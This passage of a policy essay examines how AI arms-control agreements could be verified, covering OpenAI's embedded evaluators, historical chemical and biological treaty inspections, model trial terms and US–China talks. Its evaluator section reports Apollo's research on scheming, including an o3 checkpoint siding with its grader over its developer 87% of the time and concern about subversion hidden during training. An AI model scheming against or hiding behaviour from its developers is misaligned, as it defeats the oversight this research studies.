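Altman had promised "employee-like access". In its announcement, OpenAI offered assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to their needs. It linked the programme to its commitments under a White House accord and, as Mowshowitz points out, did not mention Altman's pledge.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

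Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Mother Jones argued that an investigation isn't independent if the company has the final say on much of what the assessors examine. Mother Jones disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its account of the restrictions largely agrees with Apollo's.

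OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz considers the assessors credible and welcomes the programme, but says it does not fulfil Altman's promise.

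He is right about the promise, because an ordinary employee doesn't need permission to talk to a colleague about work. OpenAI's reply explains why a first trial might start small, but the access still isn't like an employee's.

Requiring assessors to use company-owned devices on a secured site is easier to defend than controlling their conversations. AI companies worry that evaluators will take secrets to rivals, and the device and site rules reduce that risk without making the assessment less informative. Controlling conversations limits what an assessor can learn, even though one who has already read the source code poses little extra commercial risk by talking to the engineers who wrote it. The company may still have legal reasons for caution, since California has just sued OpenAI over its safety practices.

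### What embedded evaluators could help to verify

Apollo and OpenAI have turned the four questions into claims that evidence could refute. One claim is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear attempt would disprove it, but confirming it would require evidence about all internal use, much as confirming a claim of "only inference" requires accounting for all the chips.

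Assessors have to work from samples, as data-centre verifiers do. If a model misbehaves in one recorded task in 1,000, assessors need about 3,000 random records for a 95% chance of including a bad case. They need more if AI agents read the records and miss some of the bad cases.

Access to training records could also strengthen the claim that training followed the agreed code and data, because a rerun alone doesn't reveal whether the data breaks the rules. In July Apollo proposed that outsiders examine training runs at three levels: the checkpoints, the data and the company's decisions along the way. It suggested that a pilot might start with the data used between two nearby checkpoints that behave differently. If the company had committed to hashes of that data during training, the verifier could rerun that part of the training and the assessor could read the same data. Without the hashes,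 the company could give the assessor an edited copy.

MINT Research reports some evidence that intermediate checkpoints are worth examining. Apollo tested checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one scenario, a late checkpoint sided with the system grading it over its developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. Apollo expects that dangerous tendencies may also peak during training and then disappear from view before the final version, though the o3 result doesn't show this because the later checkpoint behaved worse.

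Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims about whether a model secretly works against its developer. An agreement might need this information if it let companies continue training only under certain safety conditions. The information would be much less useful for enforcing a ceiling on compute, because training a perfectly obedient model can also exceed the ceiling.

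The trials also give companies practice in receiving inspectors, as the UK–Norway exercises did for governments. OpenAI now has some experience with escorts, controlled devices, redactions and disputes. Inspectors from a rival government would need tighter rules, but both governments could learn from what went wrong with friendly inspectors.

### What the evaluators could not tell State B

METR will study what OpenAI describes as its largest reinforcement learning run to date. To confirm that no run was larger, METR would need an inventory of OpenAI's accelerators and records of what each cluster had done. OpenAI's published summary of the resources that assessors may receive mentions checkpoints, source code, data, monitoring systems, documents and conversations, but not chip inventories or cluster schedules. Assessors would also need readings from a network tap or a power meter to check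 those records.

An evaluator in a company's offices is also unlikely to see a data centre that the company has hidden. An employee might know about it, and Baker and colleagues count on staff interviews and whistleblowers to help find secret sites. The rules of Apollo's pilot would work badly for this. Assessors have to tell OpenAI before a substantive conversation with an unapproved employee, and they can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so, which could alert readers that something is missing. An employee with evidence of a treaty violation would need a confidential way to reach the verifier.

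Even if METR or Apollo obtained all the evidence it wanted, State B would have little reason to accept its conclusion, because the company chose the assessor, agreed the scope and can keep some of the evidence out of the published report. An assessor who reports only a conclusion serves much the same purpose as the information barrier in the Trilateral Initiative, but both sides could examine that equipment before relying on it. State B has had no comparable opportunity to examine the assessor. State B could ask to send its own people or to choose the assessors jointly with State A. The company would then have to consider giving a rival government's representatives access that OpenAI has so far withheld from assessors it chose itself.

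## How companies' participation shapes the tools

OpenAI decided which employees its outside assessors could interview. A company that hosted monitoring equipment would have similar control over cables, logs and maintenance hours, and its choices would affect what engineers could build and test. Governments can't avoid this influence by leaving companies out, because they need the industry's help to develop the tools. Shih and colleagues say finding practical arrangements will require more testing and engagement with people who work in the industry.

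### What only a company can supply

A frontier developer can supply a realistic workload, with requests of every length, failing chips, software updates in the middle of the day and training jobs that stop and restart. Testers need a workload like this to measure how often a tool would raise false alarms at a frontier developer's site.

An outsider can count the cables that leave a cluster, but the company's engineers know which ones carry backups and which carry remote logins. Only the company can let someone connect a device to those cables. It could also check from its own records whether total traffic is low enough for Cankaya's cost estimate for network taps to hold.

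To measure how much monitoring equipment slows jobs, testers need access to a cluster and enough of its working time for repeated runs. Suppose a standard job takes an hour, and its duration varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2%. To measure the slowdown to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, testers need about 31 runs with the equipment and 31 without it. To measure it to within half a point, they need about 123 of each, which would occupy the cluster for more than ten days.

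The loss of secrecy is harder to measure, because the company knows best what a competitor could learn from, say, a daily count of tokens. A company that dislikes the tool has a reason to exaggerate this loss. Harack and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between transparency and security for states, and consider it the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

### Trial inspections for the chemical treaty

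Ordinary chemical plants can make ingredients for weapons, so a ban on chemical weapons had to involve private companies. In 1978 the US delegation to the treaty talks invited the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, to advise it. Tucker (1998) says in *Strengthening the BWC* that the relationship lasted several years and built trust on both sides. *Genesis and Historical Development*, a history of the treaty, dates the worldwide industry's active participation from 1986.

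At least six governments also held trial inspections before there was a treaty. Records of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, list a Yugoslav trial and West Germany's second, which practised a challenge inspection (one that follows an accusation). The Conference received New Zealand's report in February 1991, along with a report on two joint practice challenge inspections. Its papers also record Australia's report, a year later, on a trial at a plant in one of the treaty's lower-risk categories.

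Britain held four trials at military sites. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) reports that the trials used random selective access, in which inspectors see randomly selected parts of a site instead of all of it. Britain concluded that inspectors could check even nuclear weapons storage sites without learning secrets.

Random inspections are more likely to catch large violations than small ones. At a hypothetical site with 100 bunkers, inspectors who open ten at random have a 90% chance of finding forbidden shells if 20 bunkers hold them, but a 10% chance if only one does. The British government was well placed to judge whether its own secrets had stayed safe, but its judgment doesn't show how often inspectors would catch a violator.

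The United States used two trials to test a step-by-step approach, in which inspectors start with the least intrusive checks and go further only if the results require it. Several governments reported that cooperation between inspectors and plant staff was essential for settling disputes over secrets quickly. American chemical companies hosted trials too. *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004), from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says these trials helped the industry and US officials decide that the proposed inspections were effective and tolerable.

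The industry helped shape the rules on managed access, under which inspectors and hosts negotiate what the inspectors may see. A plant manager might turn off computers, lock up documents or put a cloth over a machine. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way.

France proposed a separate annex on confidential information in 1989. By 1991 negotiators had a draft that sorted information into four categories: public, available to member governments, available only to the inspectorate, and not allowed to leave the plant.

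Companies did not get everything they wanted. CEFIC, the European industry federation, wanted a proposed extra type of inspection to cover only the most dangerous group of chemicals, but most Western governments thought it also had to cover two lower-risk groups to be effective.

The American association eventually promised the Chemical Weapons Convention its "unqualified support", which Tucker considers crucial to the Senate's approval. Governments signed the convention in 1993, and it entered into force in April 1997.

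### The biological protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. From January 1995, negotiators from more than 50 countries worked on a protocol that would add one. They planned annual declarations of sites that could make weapons, investigations of suspected violations, and possibly visits to declared sites even without an accusation.

American drug companies feared these visits. Tucker cites an estimate that the DNA sequences in the microbe that produces human insulin were worth more than $1 billion. A false accusation could also damage a company's reputation. The trade association PhRMA (Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America) supported the protocol's aims in 1996 but wanted inspections only after an alleged violation, and only if three quarters of the governing council approved. On a council of 40, 11 members could block an inspection. PhRMA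 also wanted the inspected company to have the final say on what was proprietary.

Austria and Britain tried to reassure the industry by stating that declaration forms should not ask for anything commercially sensitive (quoted in Pearson, 1998, *The BTWC Protocol Implementation*). But the White House did not consult PhRMA when it prepared the US negotiating position announced in January 1998. Tucker says this worsened distrust and contrasts it with the invitation to chemical manufacturers 20 years earlier.

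*Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000) sets out a joint position by members of the drug industry group PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists. Both groups supported declarations, challenge investigations and managed access. They disagreed about visits without an accusation, which the scientists considered essential and the industry considered not worth the risk.

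Negotiators had some trial evidence. Britain and Brazil reported on a joint practice visit in July 1996. Pearson (1999), in *Visits*, says the visit showed the benefit of letting inspectors stay longer to give the host technical advice. This is a reason for a host to welcome a visit, but it doesn't show whether a visit would expose a weapons programme.

A US law of November 1999 required trial inspections at companies, government sites and universities. CSIS reported five years later that the Clinton and Bush administrations had both ignored it. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol. It argued that traditional inspections could not establish compliance, that the draft would put "national security and confidential business information at risk" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025), and that countries such as Iran would use it to attack export controls. The trials the 1999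 law required could have tested at American plants whether inspections put such information at risk. In December 2001 the United States called for an end to the negotiating group's mandate, and the talks collapsed.

### Why the outcomes differed

Tucker's explanation is that chemical companies helped write the rules and drug companies did not. He warned in 1998 that the resulting hostility could stop the Senate from ratifying the protocol. But the US government rejected the draft before it reached the Senate. The joint position of August 2000 also shows that industry had accepted much of the system by then.

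Government policy explains more than company influence does. For three years, US agencies could not agree on a negotiating position. The departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce wanted less intrusive inspections, partly to protect military research, and many Pentagon officials thought the treaty could not be verified. Britain and most of Europe also had drug companies with secrets to protect, but their governments wanted random visits. American companies may have strengthened the sceptics' case, but the sceptics also had reasons unrelated to companies.

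Biological weapons were also harder to monitor than chemical ones. A militarily useful stock of mustard gas or sarin takes tons of material and a large plant, but a few kilograms of dried anthrax would be enough for an effective weapon, and a 50-litre fermenter could produce a deadly arsenal in weeks. Will Carpenter, who had represented American chemical manufacturers in the earlier talks, told CSIS that if the difficulty of monitoring a nuclear treaty was 1, the difficulty for a chemical treaty would be 10 to 100 and for a biological one 100 to 1,000. These numbers are one expert's impression. Carpenter still helped to plan biological trial inspections, so he evidently didn't think the difficulty made them pointless.

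Alarming events do not explain the difference between the chemical and biological talks well. Iraq's use of poison gas in the 1980s gave the chemical talks momentum, but the biological talks had comparable shocks. Russia admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run a secret weapons programme, and Iraq admitted its own in 1995. The United States called for an end to the biological talks only months after the anthrax attacks of 2001.

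US policy therefore seems the best explanation for the collapse, and the subject's difficulty made that policy easier to defend. Industry's exclusion probably mattered less, though it deprived the protocol of a possible ally. The chemical talks had more trials, but they also had earlier consultation and an easier subject, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of trials.

### What a company's consent changes

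Companies have good reason to prefer that a trial test a narrow claim, because inspectors then see less of their other work. A developer might offer its inference cluster for a trial and exclude its training cluster. Pearson warned about a similar exemption in 1999, when some governments wanted to limit random visits to defence and high-containment laboratories. He expected declarations from any exempt group to become less accurate.

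Sweden proposed 50 random visits a year. With 1,000 declared sites, each would have a 5% chance of a visit each year and a 23% chance over five years, while an exempt site would have no chance of one. The United States and Japan replied that violators would use secret sites instead, but CSIS points out that the Soviet Union and Iraq both hid weapons work behind apparently commercial activity. In an AI trial, the company could choose the first cluster, while outsiders wrote the claim and picked the machines to check. The report would list the types of cluster the company had excluded.

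The company may also want the tool to be optional, as Nvidia's location software is, because an untested device can interrupt a service that customers depend on. The US position of January 1998 included both voluntary visits, at the discretion of the site's officials, and compulsory visits to clear up problems with a declaration. A company with something to hide would decline a voluntary visit.

Companies can join a trial voluntarily under rules that keep them from switching off the tool unnoticed. A company could disconnect a faulty device immediately, but it would have to record the time and the reason. The cluster would count as unverified until the device was working again. If the company left the trial early, the report would give the date and the company's explanation.

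The chemical treaty's draft categories offer a useful starting point for deciding what data may leave the building:

| Draft chemical category | Possible equivalent in an AI trial |
|---|---|
| Public | Detection rate and false-alarm rate |
| Member governments | The site's location and number of accelerators |
| Inspectorate only | Hashes, power readings and alarm records |
| Never leaves the site | Model weights, source code and customers' prompts |

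A company could undermine an inspection by labeling incriminating records confidential. In Iraq, United Nations inspectors checked plant records and found that 17 tons of imported material for growing bacteria were unaccounted for. An ordinary company might well call such records confidential. A fairer rule would let a company black out the supplier and the price but not the quantity. For an AI cluster, the company could black out a job's name but not its chip-hours. Klotz and colleagues also propose that information should not count as confidential if it is already public, if the inspectors already have it, or if they obtain it lawfully from someone else.

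Payment affects how much checking takes place. The chemical industry favoured a separate agreement for each plant, because each had different secrets. Greco considered these agreements too costly, and Sweden proposed dropping them. If writing an agreement costs as much as one inspection, a fixed budget covers half as many first inspections as it would without agreements. A company that pays for the tool may also steer the engineers towards a cheaper or less revealing one.

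A public fund could instead pay for the equipment, the attack team and the report, while the host paid its own staff. The fund could also compensate the host for lost time at a rate fixed in advance, whatever the trial found. At $2 per accelerator-hour, four hours of downtime on 1,024 accelerators would cost $8,192, a small sum for keeping the host out of decisions about the design.

Publishing trial results raises the risk of a security breach and of a false accusation. But if a company can decide whether to publish after seeing the results, the public record may be misleading. Suppose ten companies hold trials, three get bad results, and those three block publication. The record would then show seven successes and no failures. Greco warned of a related problem in nuclear inspection, where the international agency had protected secrets well but published too little to maintain confidence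 in the treaties. The parties can prevent selective publication by setting the rules before the first test, as Lucid has promised to do, and by barring redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable, as OpenAI and Apollo have agreed.

### Terms for a trial

Suppose a frontier developer agrees to host network taps and power meters on a cluster of 1,024 accelerators, in 16 racks of 64. The claim is that no more than 1% of any day's chip-hours went to training. The measurements last 60 days, and testers plant one training job a day, which doesn't count towards the 1%. If the system catches every planted job, that is just enough to show a 95% detection rate. The parties might sign these terms:

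| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Scope | All 1,024 accelerators for 60 days. Testers may not study model quality, prices or customers. Changing the claim requires both sides' written consent. |
| Access | Testers choose which records and racks to check. The company may escort them and cover unrelated equipment, but must offer another way to answer their question. |
| Advance notice | Ten working days for installation, 24 hours for a physical check, and none for choosing records to recompute. |
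| Redaction limits | The company may remove weights, code, prompts, names and prices. It may not remove chip-hours, times, alarms, outages or unfavourable conclusions. |
| Publication | The report comes out 60 days after the last measurement. The company may delay the details of an unrepaired flaw once, for 30 days, but not the fact that the flaw exists. |
| Refusals | Testers may publish what they asked for, when the company refused, the reason it gave and how the refusal affects their conclusions. |

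The notice periods differ because some evidence is easier to remove. The operator can't alter a traffic record after committing to its hash, but it could pull out an undeclared cable in minutes. Cameras would therefore have to film the racks from before the company was told of a physical check until the testers arrived.

The term on refusals adapts a rule from the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. Greco explains that an escort could refuse to open certain areas or containers but had to declare whether they held any equipment limited by the treaty. An AI company that kept testers away from a rack would have to state in writing whether the rack had done any training.

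Trials also need someone to settle disputes over confidential information. The industry experts convened by CSIS planned five-day trials with an independent ombudsman, who could see everything and would write a separate evaluation. They also let companies redact confidential information unrelated to the treaty. In the AI trial, an ombudsman could read the original documents on site and rule on disputed redactions within five working days. In a trial between rival states, both governments would have to agree on the ombudsman.

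In a hypothetical test, an alarm sounds on day 40 and the testers ask for the job log of one rack. The company refuses because the log would reveal the design of an unreleased model. It declares that the rack did no training and offers a list of chip-hours with the job names removed. The ombudsman reads the full log and confirms that the list matches it, but can't tell whether the log itself is accurate. The traffic records for that rack are missing because the rack's network tap had failed.

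The rack accounts for 6.25% of the chip-hours on day 40, though only 0.1% of those in the whole trial. The claim allows at most 1% a day for training, so the rack alone could have exceeded the limit. If the other evidence is complete, the testers can confirm the claim for the other 59 days. For day 40, they have to report that they could not confirm it and that the company refused them the log.

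## Whether a trial brings an agreement closer or delays it

If a trial confirms a claim on 59 days out of 60, a government that wants an agreement can cite the 59 days, and one that doesn't can cite the remaining day and ask for another trial. The history of nuclear arms control doesn't settle whether trials are more likely to bring an agreement closer or delay it. People who have written about AI agreements also disagree, mostly over what governments should do while engineers are still developing the tools.

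### Tools take time to build

If nobody builds the tools until a crisis comes, negotiators will have to write an agreement around whatever tools exist then. The Institute for Progress expects that an agreement written today would mean large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. It says that, by optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification.

The institute wants a narrower limit. Governments would set thresholds for dangerous automation of AI research, and companies that crossed one would move staff and chips to safety work or to serving customers. Fist and colleagues say this will be impossible without preparation now. The chips would keep running, so a verifier would have to distinguish one kind of work from another, which the untested tools are meant to do.

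The AI Futures Project's forecasters ran into the same problem when they drafted their scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. They had scheduled a US–Chinese agreement before the tools for it existed, so they added a crash programme to build them. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander puts the development time at one to two years. He wrote the post as his own opinion, after contributing some text to the scenario and recommending grants to organisations that build the tools. Harack and colleagues allowed five years for tools that could verify rules on data-centre computation.

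Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, along with a summary that gives its cost estimates. The first hardware would cost billions of dollars, but less than ten billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. Most of this equipment doesn't exist yet.

MIRI does not think an agreement has to wait for this testing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at MIRI, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large-scale training and dangerous research. MIRI thinks physical inspections, or switching chips off, can be used until better tools exist. Switching chips off is crude but easy to check, because even an imprecise power meter can show that a site is drawing almost no power.

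A shutdown is also expensive. At $2 per accelerator-hour, a site with 100,000 idle accelerators loses about $1.75 billion of computing a year. Scher and colleagues want to preserve access to today's safe AI applications, which a general shutdown would undermine. The Institute for Progress warns that without better tools, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. MIRI would accept a pause. The two organisations therefore disagree more about whether a pause would be tolerable than about what is possible now, and a government's answer will depend on how dangerous it thinks the next year of AI research is.

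### What people learn from a trial

Negotiators also need to know what burdens monitoring would place on the side that accepts it. Harack and colleagues argue that research in the next few years can improve the prospects for agreement by making monitoring less expensive and reducing security concerns. A government that has measured a 1% slowdown and knows which data leave the building can negotiate over both. Without that information, its security agencies will probably assume the worst about both.

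A trial can also turn a developer that was open to monitoring against it, for example if a network tap reveals far more information than its designers expected. Without a trial, however, the leak would be discovered only after the agreement was signed, when a rival government's inspectors were already reading the tap's output.

During a trial, officials can practise handling alarms while a mistaken accusation would do little harm. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* recommends that every investigation end by attributing the alarm to error or to malice. It cites the overconfident assessments of Iraq's weapons programmes as a warning against escalating over ambiguous technical signs.

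The Institute for Progress proposes a contest that comes close to a rehearsal for verifying an agreement. Teams, which could include national AI institutes and companies, would each get a cluster of under 1 megawatt and a budget for building verification tools. They would sign mock agreements about how to use their chips. Organisers would pay prizes to teams that broke an agreement undetected and to teams that proved another team had broken one. This would give inspectors practice against opponents who want to win, although the teams would have much less at stake than a state that could lose a technological lead.

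Kokotajlo expects a real agreement to depend on hundreds of officials on each side talking constantly, rather than on a single signing. He compares this to the Second World War, when American and Soviet staff planned supplies and invasions together while Soviet spies were inside the US atomic bomb project. A joint trial could start some of these working relationships, though the ones formed in 1988 were not enough to bring later tools into use.

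### A timetable

Suppose two governments need 12 months to negotiate. Engineers need 18 months to build the tools and complete a first test, and each failed test adds 6 months of repairs. If the tools pass each test with probability *p*, the average number of failures before the first pass is (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*, so:

average months to working tools = 18 + 6 × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

At a 50% pass rate, the engineers can expect one failure, which gives 24 months. The governments can combine the two jobs in several ways.

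| Arrangement | Average month of signature | Average month tools are ready | Months under agreement without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool work starts after signature | 12 | 36 | 24 |
| Talks and tool work start together | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| The same, but signature waits for a pass | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Talks start only after a pass | 36 | 24 | 0 |

In the second and third rows, the same engineers run the same tests, and the tools are ready in the same month. Signature moves from month 12 to month 24 only because the governments have decided not to sign until the tools pass.

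The wait could also be much longer than average. There is a 1 in 16 chance that the tools will fail four times and still not have passed by month 36. If the pass rate is 25%, the average rises to 36 months. Governments could reduce the risk by putting an expiry date on the condition. If the condition expired at month 24, signature would come at month 18 half the time and at month 24 otherwise, or at month 21 on average.

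Comparing the first two rows shows that, if the parties keep chips switched off until the tools are ready, starting early saves a 100,000-accelerator site a year of idleness, worth about $1.75 billion. Plan A puts the chance that it, or something like it, will happen at 5% to 20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Even at 5%, the expected saving at that one site is about $88 million. The Institute for Progress thinks an ideal prototyping cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars, though a full programme would cost more.

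Signing at month 12 means relying on weaker checks for a year, and a government could reasonably refuse. In the invented scores used earlier, a state gets 3 a year if both sides hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Signing early is then better than another year of racing if the chance that the rival complies is above one third. But those scores treat each year separately. If a year of secret training could give the rival a permanent lead, the state would want a much higher chance of compliance and might insist on switching chips off in the meantime.

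The example also assumes that the talks take 12 months whatever the engineers do. Trials might shorten the talks by resolving questions about secrecy that would otherwise delay negotiators. They might also lengthen the talks if officials feel less urgency because better tools are on the way. There is no good evidence on the size of either effect.

### When research takes the place of a decision

A government under pressure to act can fund a trial and postpone the decision on an agreement. This is the bottom row of the timetable, where talks don't begin until the tools have passed. Some opponents of a full nuclear test ban welcomed long arguments over monitoring instruments because the arguments delayed a decision.

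Governments can also delay an agreement without acting in bad faith, if they mistake a political dispute for a technical one. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A makes this mistake. The United States and China may both fear losing control of AI, he writes, and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the thresholds and who inspects sites with military links. Plan A would give Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up. The United States may find those terms unacceptable, while China would see a deal that protected the American lead as containment. Verification tools can't produce an agreement if either country rejects how it divides the benefits.

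He also doubts that any system is "trustless", the word Plan A's supporters use for an agreement that doesn't depend on goodwill. Each side still has to trust the initial declarations of compute, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that Plan A's transparency lets each country see what the others are training, but bargaining power still determines which practices get banned.

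Friedman is right that a successful test wouldn't settle any of this. A report from the Institute for Progress illustrates the difficulty. It recommends both preparing verification with China and tightening controls on chips and chip-making equipment to extend the American lead. The institute thinks a longer lead would give Washington more time and leverage, but Chinese officials could read the same proposals as a plan to put China further behind while subjecting it to inspections.

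But he doesn't oppose holding trials, though his argument counts against relying on them. He calls verification research a sensible investment, and says a credible plan would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse. This suggests a way to avoid the delay in the timetable. The parties could sign at month 12 and immediately declare their large data centres and admit inspectors, while a ceiling on training took effect only when the tools had passed. Waiting for the tools would then delay only the ceiling instead of the whole agreement.

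A government that means to use a trial's result can announce beforehand what it will do if the tool passes. If it won't, a pass is unlikely to change its policy, and the trial is probably replacing a decision.

### When the pass mark keeps moving

Critics can respond to each successful test by asking for a harder one. Suppose a system has met the earlier mark of 95% by catching 59 planted training jobs out of 59, and a sceptical official then asks for 99%. The verifier can reach that level with only about 460 random checks instead of 300. But to prove it, the system would have to catch 299 planted jobs out of 299. At one job a day, the trial would take ten months instead of two.

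Raising the pass mark after failures is worse. Suppose the tools have a 50% chance of passing the first test, but after each failure critics add requirements that halve the chance of passing the next one. The tools then have a 29% chance of never passing, even with unlimited attempts. If the chance stayed at 50%, they would be almost certain to pass eventually.

Setting the targets before the first test, as Lucid Computing has done for its 18-month trial, would make it harder to keep adding requirements. But some new requirements are justified. If attackers find a way to replay old power readings, it would be foolish to accept the meter just because nobody had thought of that attack when the parties wrote the targets. The parties could allow new requirements when someone demonstrates a working attack, and refuse requests that only round a target up. Even then, a trial's organisers can't bind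 a legislature that votes on the agreement years later.

### When a failure becomes public

Opponents of an agreement need only one failed trial to cite against it. If five independent tools each have a 50% chance of passing, there is a 97% chance that at least one fails and the same chance that at least one passes. Opponents and supporters will therefore nearly always both have an example, but the failure will probably get more attention. In 1988, the Soviet news agency used an American instrument's ordinary measurement error to accuse the United States of breaking the treaty limit.

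A state that wants to cheat may already know about a flaw that testers hide from the public, and if the flaw were discovered after the agreement was signed, it would damage confidence in every other check. It is therefore better to publish the failure with enough detail to show what it affects. For instance, if a red team forges the signed statements from one management card, that is little evidence of a problem with a power meter outside the building. The testers can then publish the repair and the second attack in the same place.

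A trial won't persuade someone who opposes any limit, but it may help an undecided official. Lucid Computing notes that Amodo's review ranks adversarial testing among the least developed parts of the field. Governments currently have too few published failures to learn from.

### When only one country runs the trial

Almost all the trials so far have taken place in the United States or allied countries, using tools built by their own engineers. A Chinese official can't tell from the results whether a tested device contains a backdoor, or whether the testers withheld their best attack. Americans would have the same doubts about a Chinese trial.

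The Institute for Progress accepts that US government involvement might reduce foreign confidence in the tools, and says other governments would ideally take part in the research or at least be able to see it. But it puts speed first, because an international programme would take time to set up. This is defensible for early prototypes, which engineers will replace anyway. It is harder to defend for a finished device, because a state that had no part in the design may want to start its own tests from the beginning, which could add another 18 months to the timetable.

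In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues for "AI safety in parallel", which he presents as a modest and pragmatic alternative to joint work. For verification, this could mean that each country tests its own tools on its own clusters and shares its methods and results with the other. Neither would have to admit the other's engineers, but each would have to rely on the other's account of its tests. The exchange could therefore improve the tools without showing that they work against a rival.

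### What a joint trial would need

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) finds that verification may be one of the more suitable areas for cooperation. Joint research can expose sensitive information or help a rival build more dangerous systems. A better power meter does not make anyone's model more capable, so the risk of helping a rival build dangerous systems is smaller in joint work on verification than in joint work on the models themselves.

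The most recent work on the subject is the Safe AI Forum's paper of 24 November 2026. Shih and colleagues start by turning a policy goal into concrete, checkable claims. They then discuss three complementary approaches to verification (oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based) and what research would need for both countries to trust it. Plausible examples of the approaches are embedded assessors, cryptographic proofs and network taps, respectively. The paper is a basis for discussion, and neither government has adopted it.

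A trial like this would first need one claim that both governments wanted to test, with the same pass marks in both countries. The claim could be, for example, that no large training run took place on a particular cluster in June. If Washington tested for training while Beijing tested for military use, neither government would learn much from the other's result.

Both sides would also have to examine the equipment. One country could build 20 identical devices and let the other choose ten at random to take apart, and the remaining ten would go into the clusters. If the builder had tampered with one device, the inspectors would have a 50% chance of picking it. If it had tampered with two, they would have a 76% chance of picking at least one. They would find the tampering only if they could recognise it. A flaw in the design would be in all 20 devices, so the inspectors would also need the plans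 and enough time to study them.

Each country would host the trial once, as in 1988. Choosing which chip to test is a practical difficulty, because Chinese data centres run both Nvidia and Chinese accelerators. The Institute for Progress notes that the US government has approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Both hosts could therefore start with the H200, which Amodo's pilot and the coil experiments use, and repeat the trial on a Chinese chip later. Export restrictions might also delay the measuring equipment, as they did with the seismic station planned for Obninsk.

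The two governments would have to agree on who may attack the equipment and what the attackers must reveal. A national laboratory that finds a serious flaw has a reason to keep it secret for later use. Each side could give the other a hash of every finding on the day it was found, but a laboratory could still leave a flaw unrecorded. A team from the other country testing the same devices might find that flaw independently.

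Finally, a joint trial needs rules for announcing results, including who speaks first and what both sides will say if the tool raises a false alarm. It also needs officials with the authority to agree to all this, and the US–China dialogue is the most obvious place to find them.

### What the dialogue commits the two governments to

The talks grew out of President Trump's meeting with President Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, while Washington at first did not issue a matching statement. On 25 September, after the two presidents met again, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement the next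 day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

These announcements commit the governments to talk and to keep a channel open for incidents. They do not limit AI development or give inspectors access to any site. As of early December 2026, neither government was known to have publicly committed to testing verification tools with the other.

The Institute for Progress wants the United States and China to use their talks to discuss which verification technologies they would adopt and whether they would audit each other or bring in a third party. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a coordinating group with subgroups that include technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists. Such a subgroup could agree on a claim and inspect a device without waiting for the presidents to meet again. An article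 published by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, urges both governments to move quickly and purposefully. It cites signs that AI developers in both countries are starting to agree that safety is important.

The dialogue could become a substitute for commitment if it only produces more meetings. As a modest early test, the two sides could try to agree on the wording of one claim by a fixed date. This would cost almost nothing and reveal no secrets, and engineers in both countries could start work on it separately.

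### What the White House accord commits companies to

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

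An external auditor could be useful to a later agreement if the audit covered what a company's chips were doing. The reported terms don't require that, nor do they require a company to host a network tap, declare its accelerators or share any finding with a foreign government. China is not a party, and neither are Amazon and Microsoft, which own many of the data centres that AI developers use. A developer that wanted to host a trial on rented machines might therefore still need permission from a company that hasn't signed.
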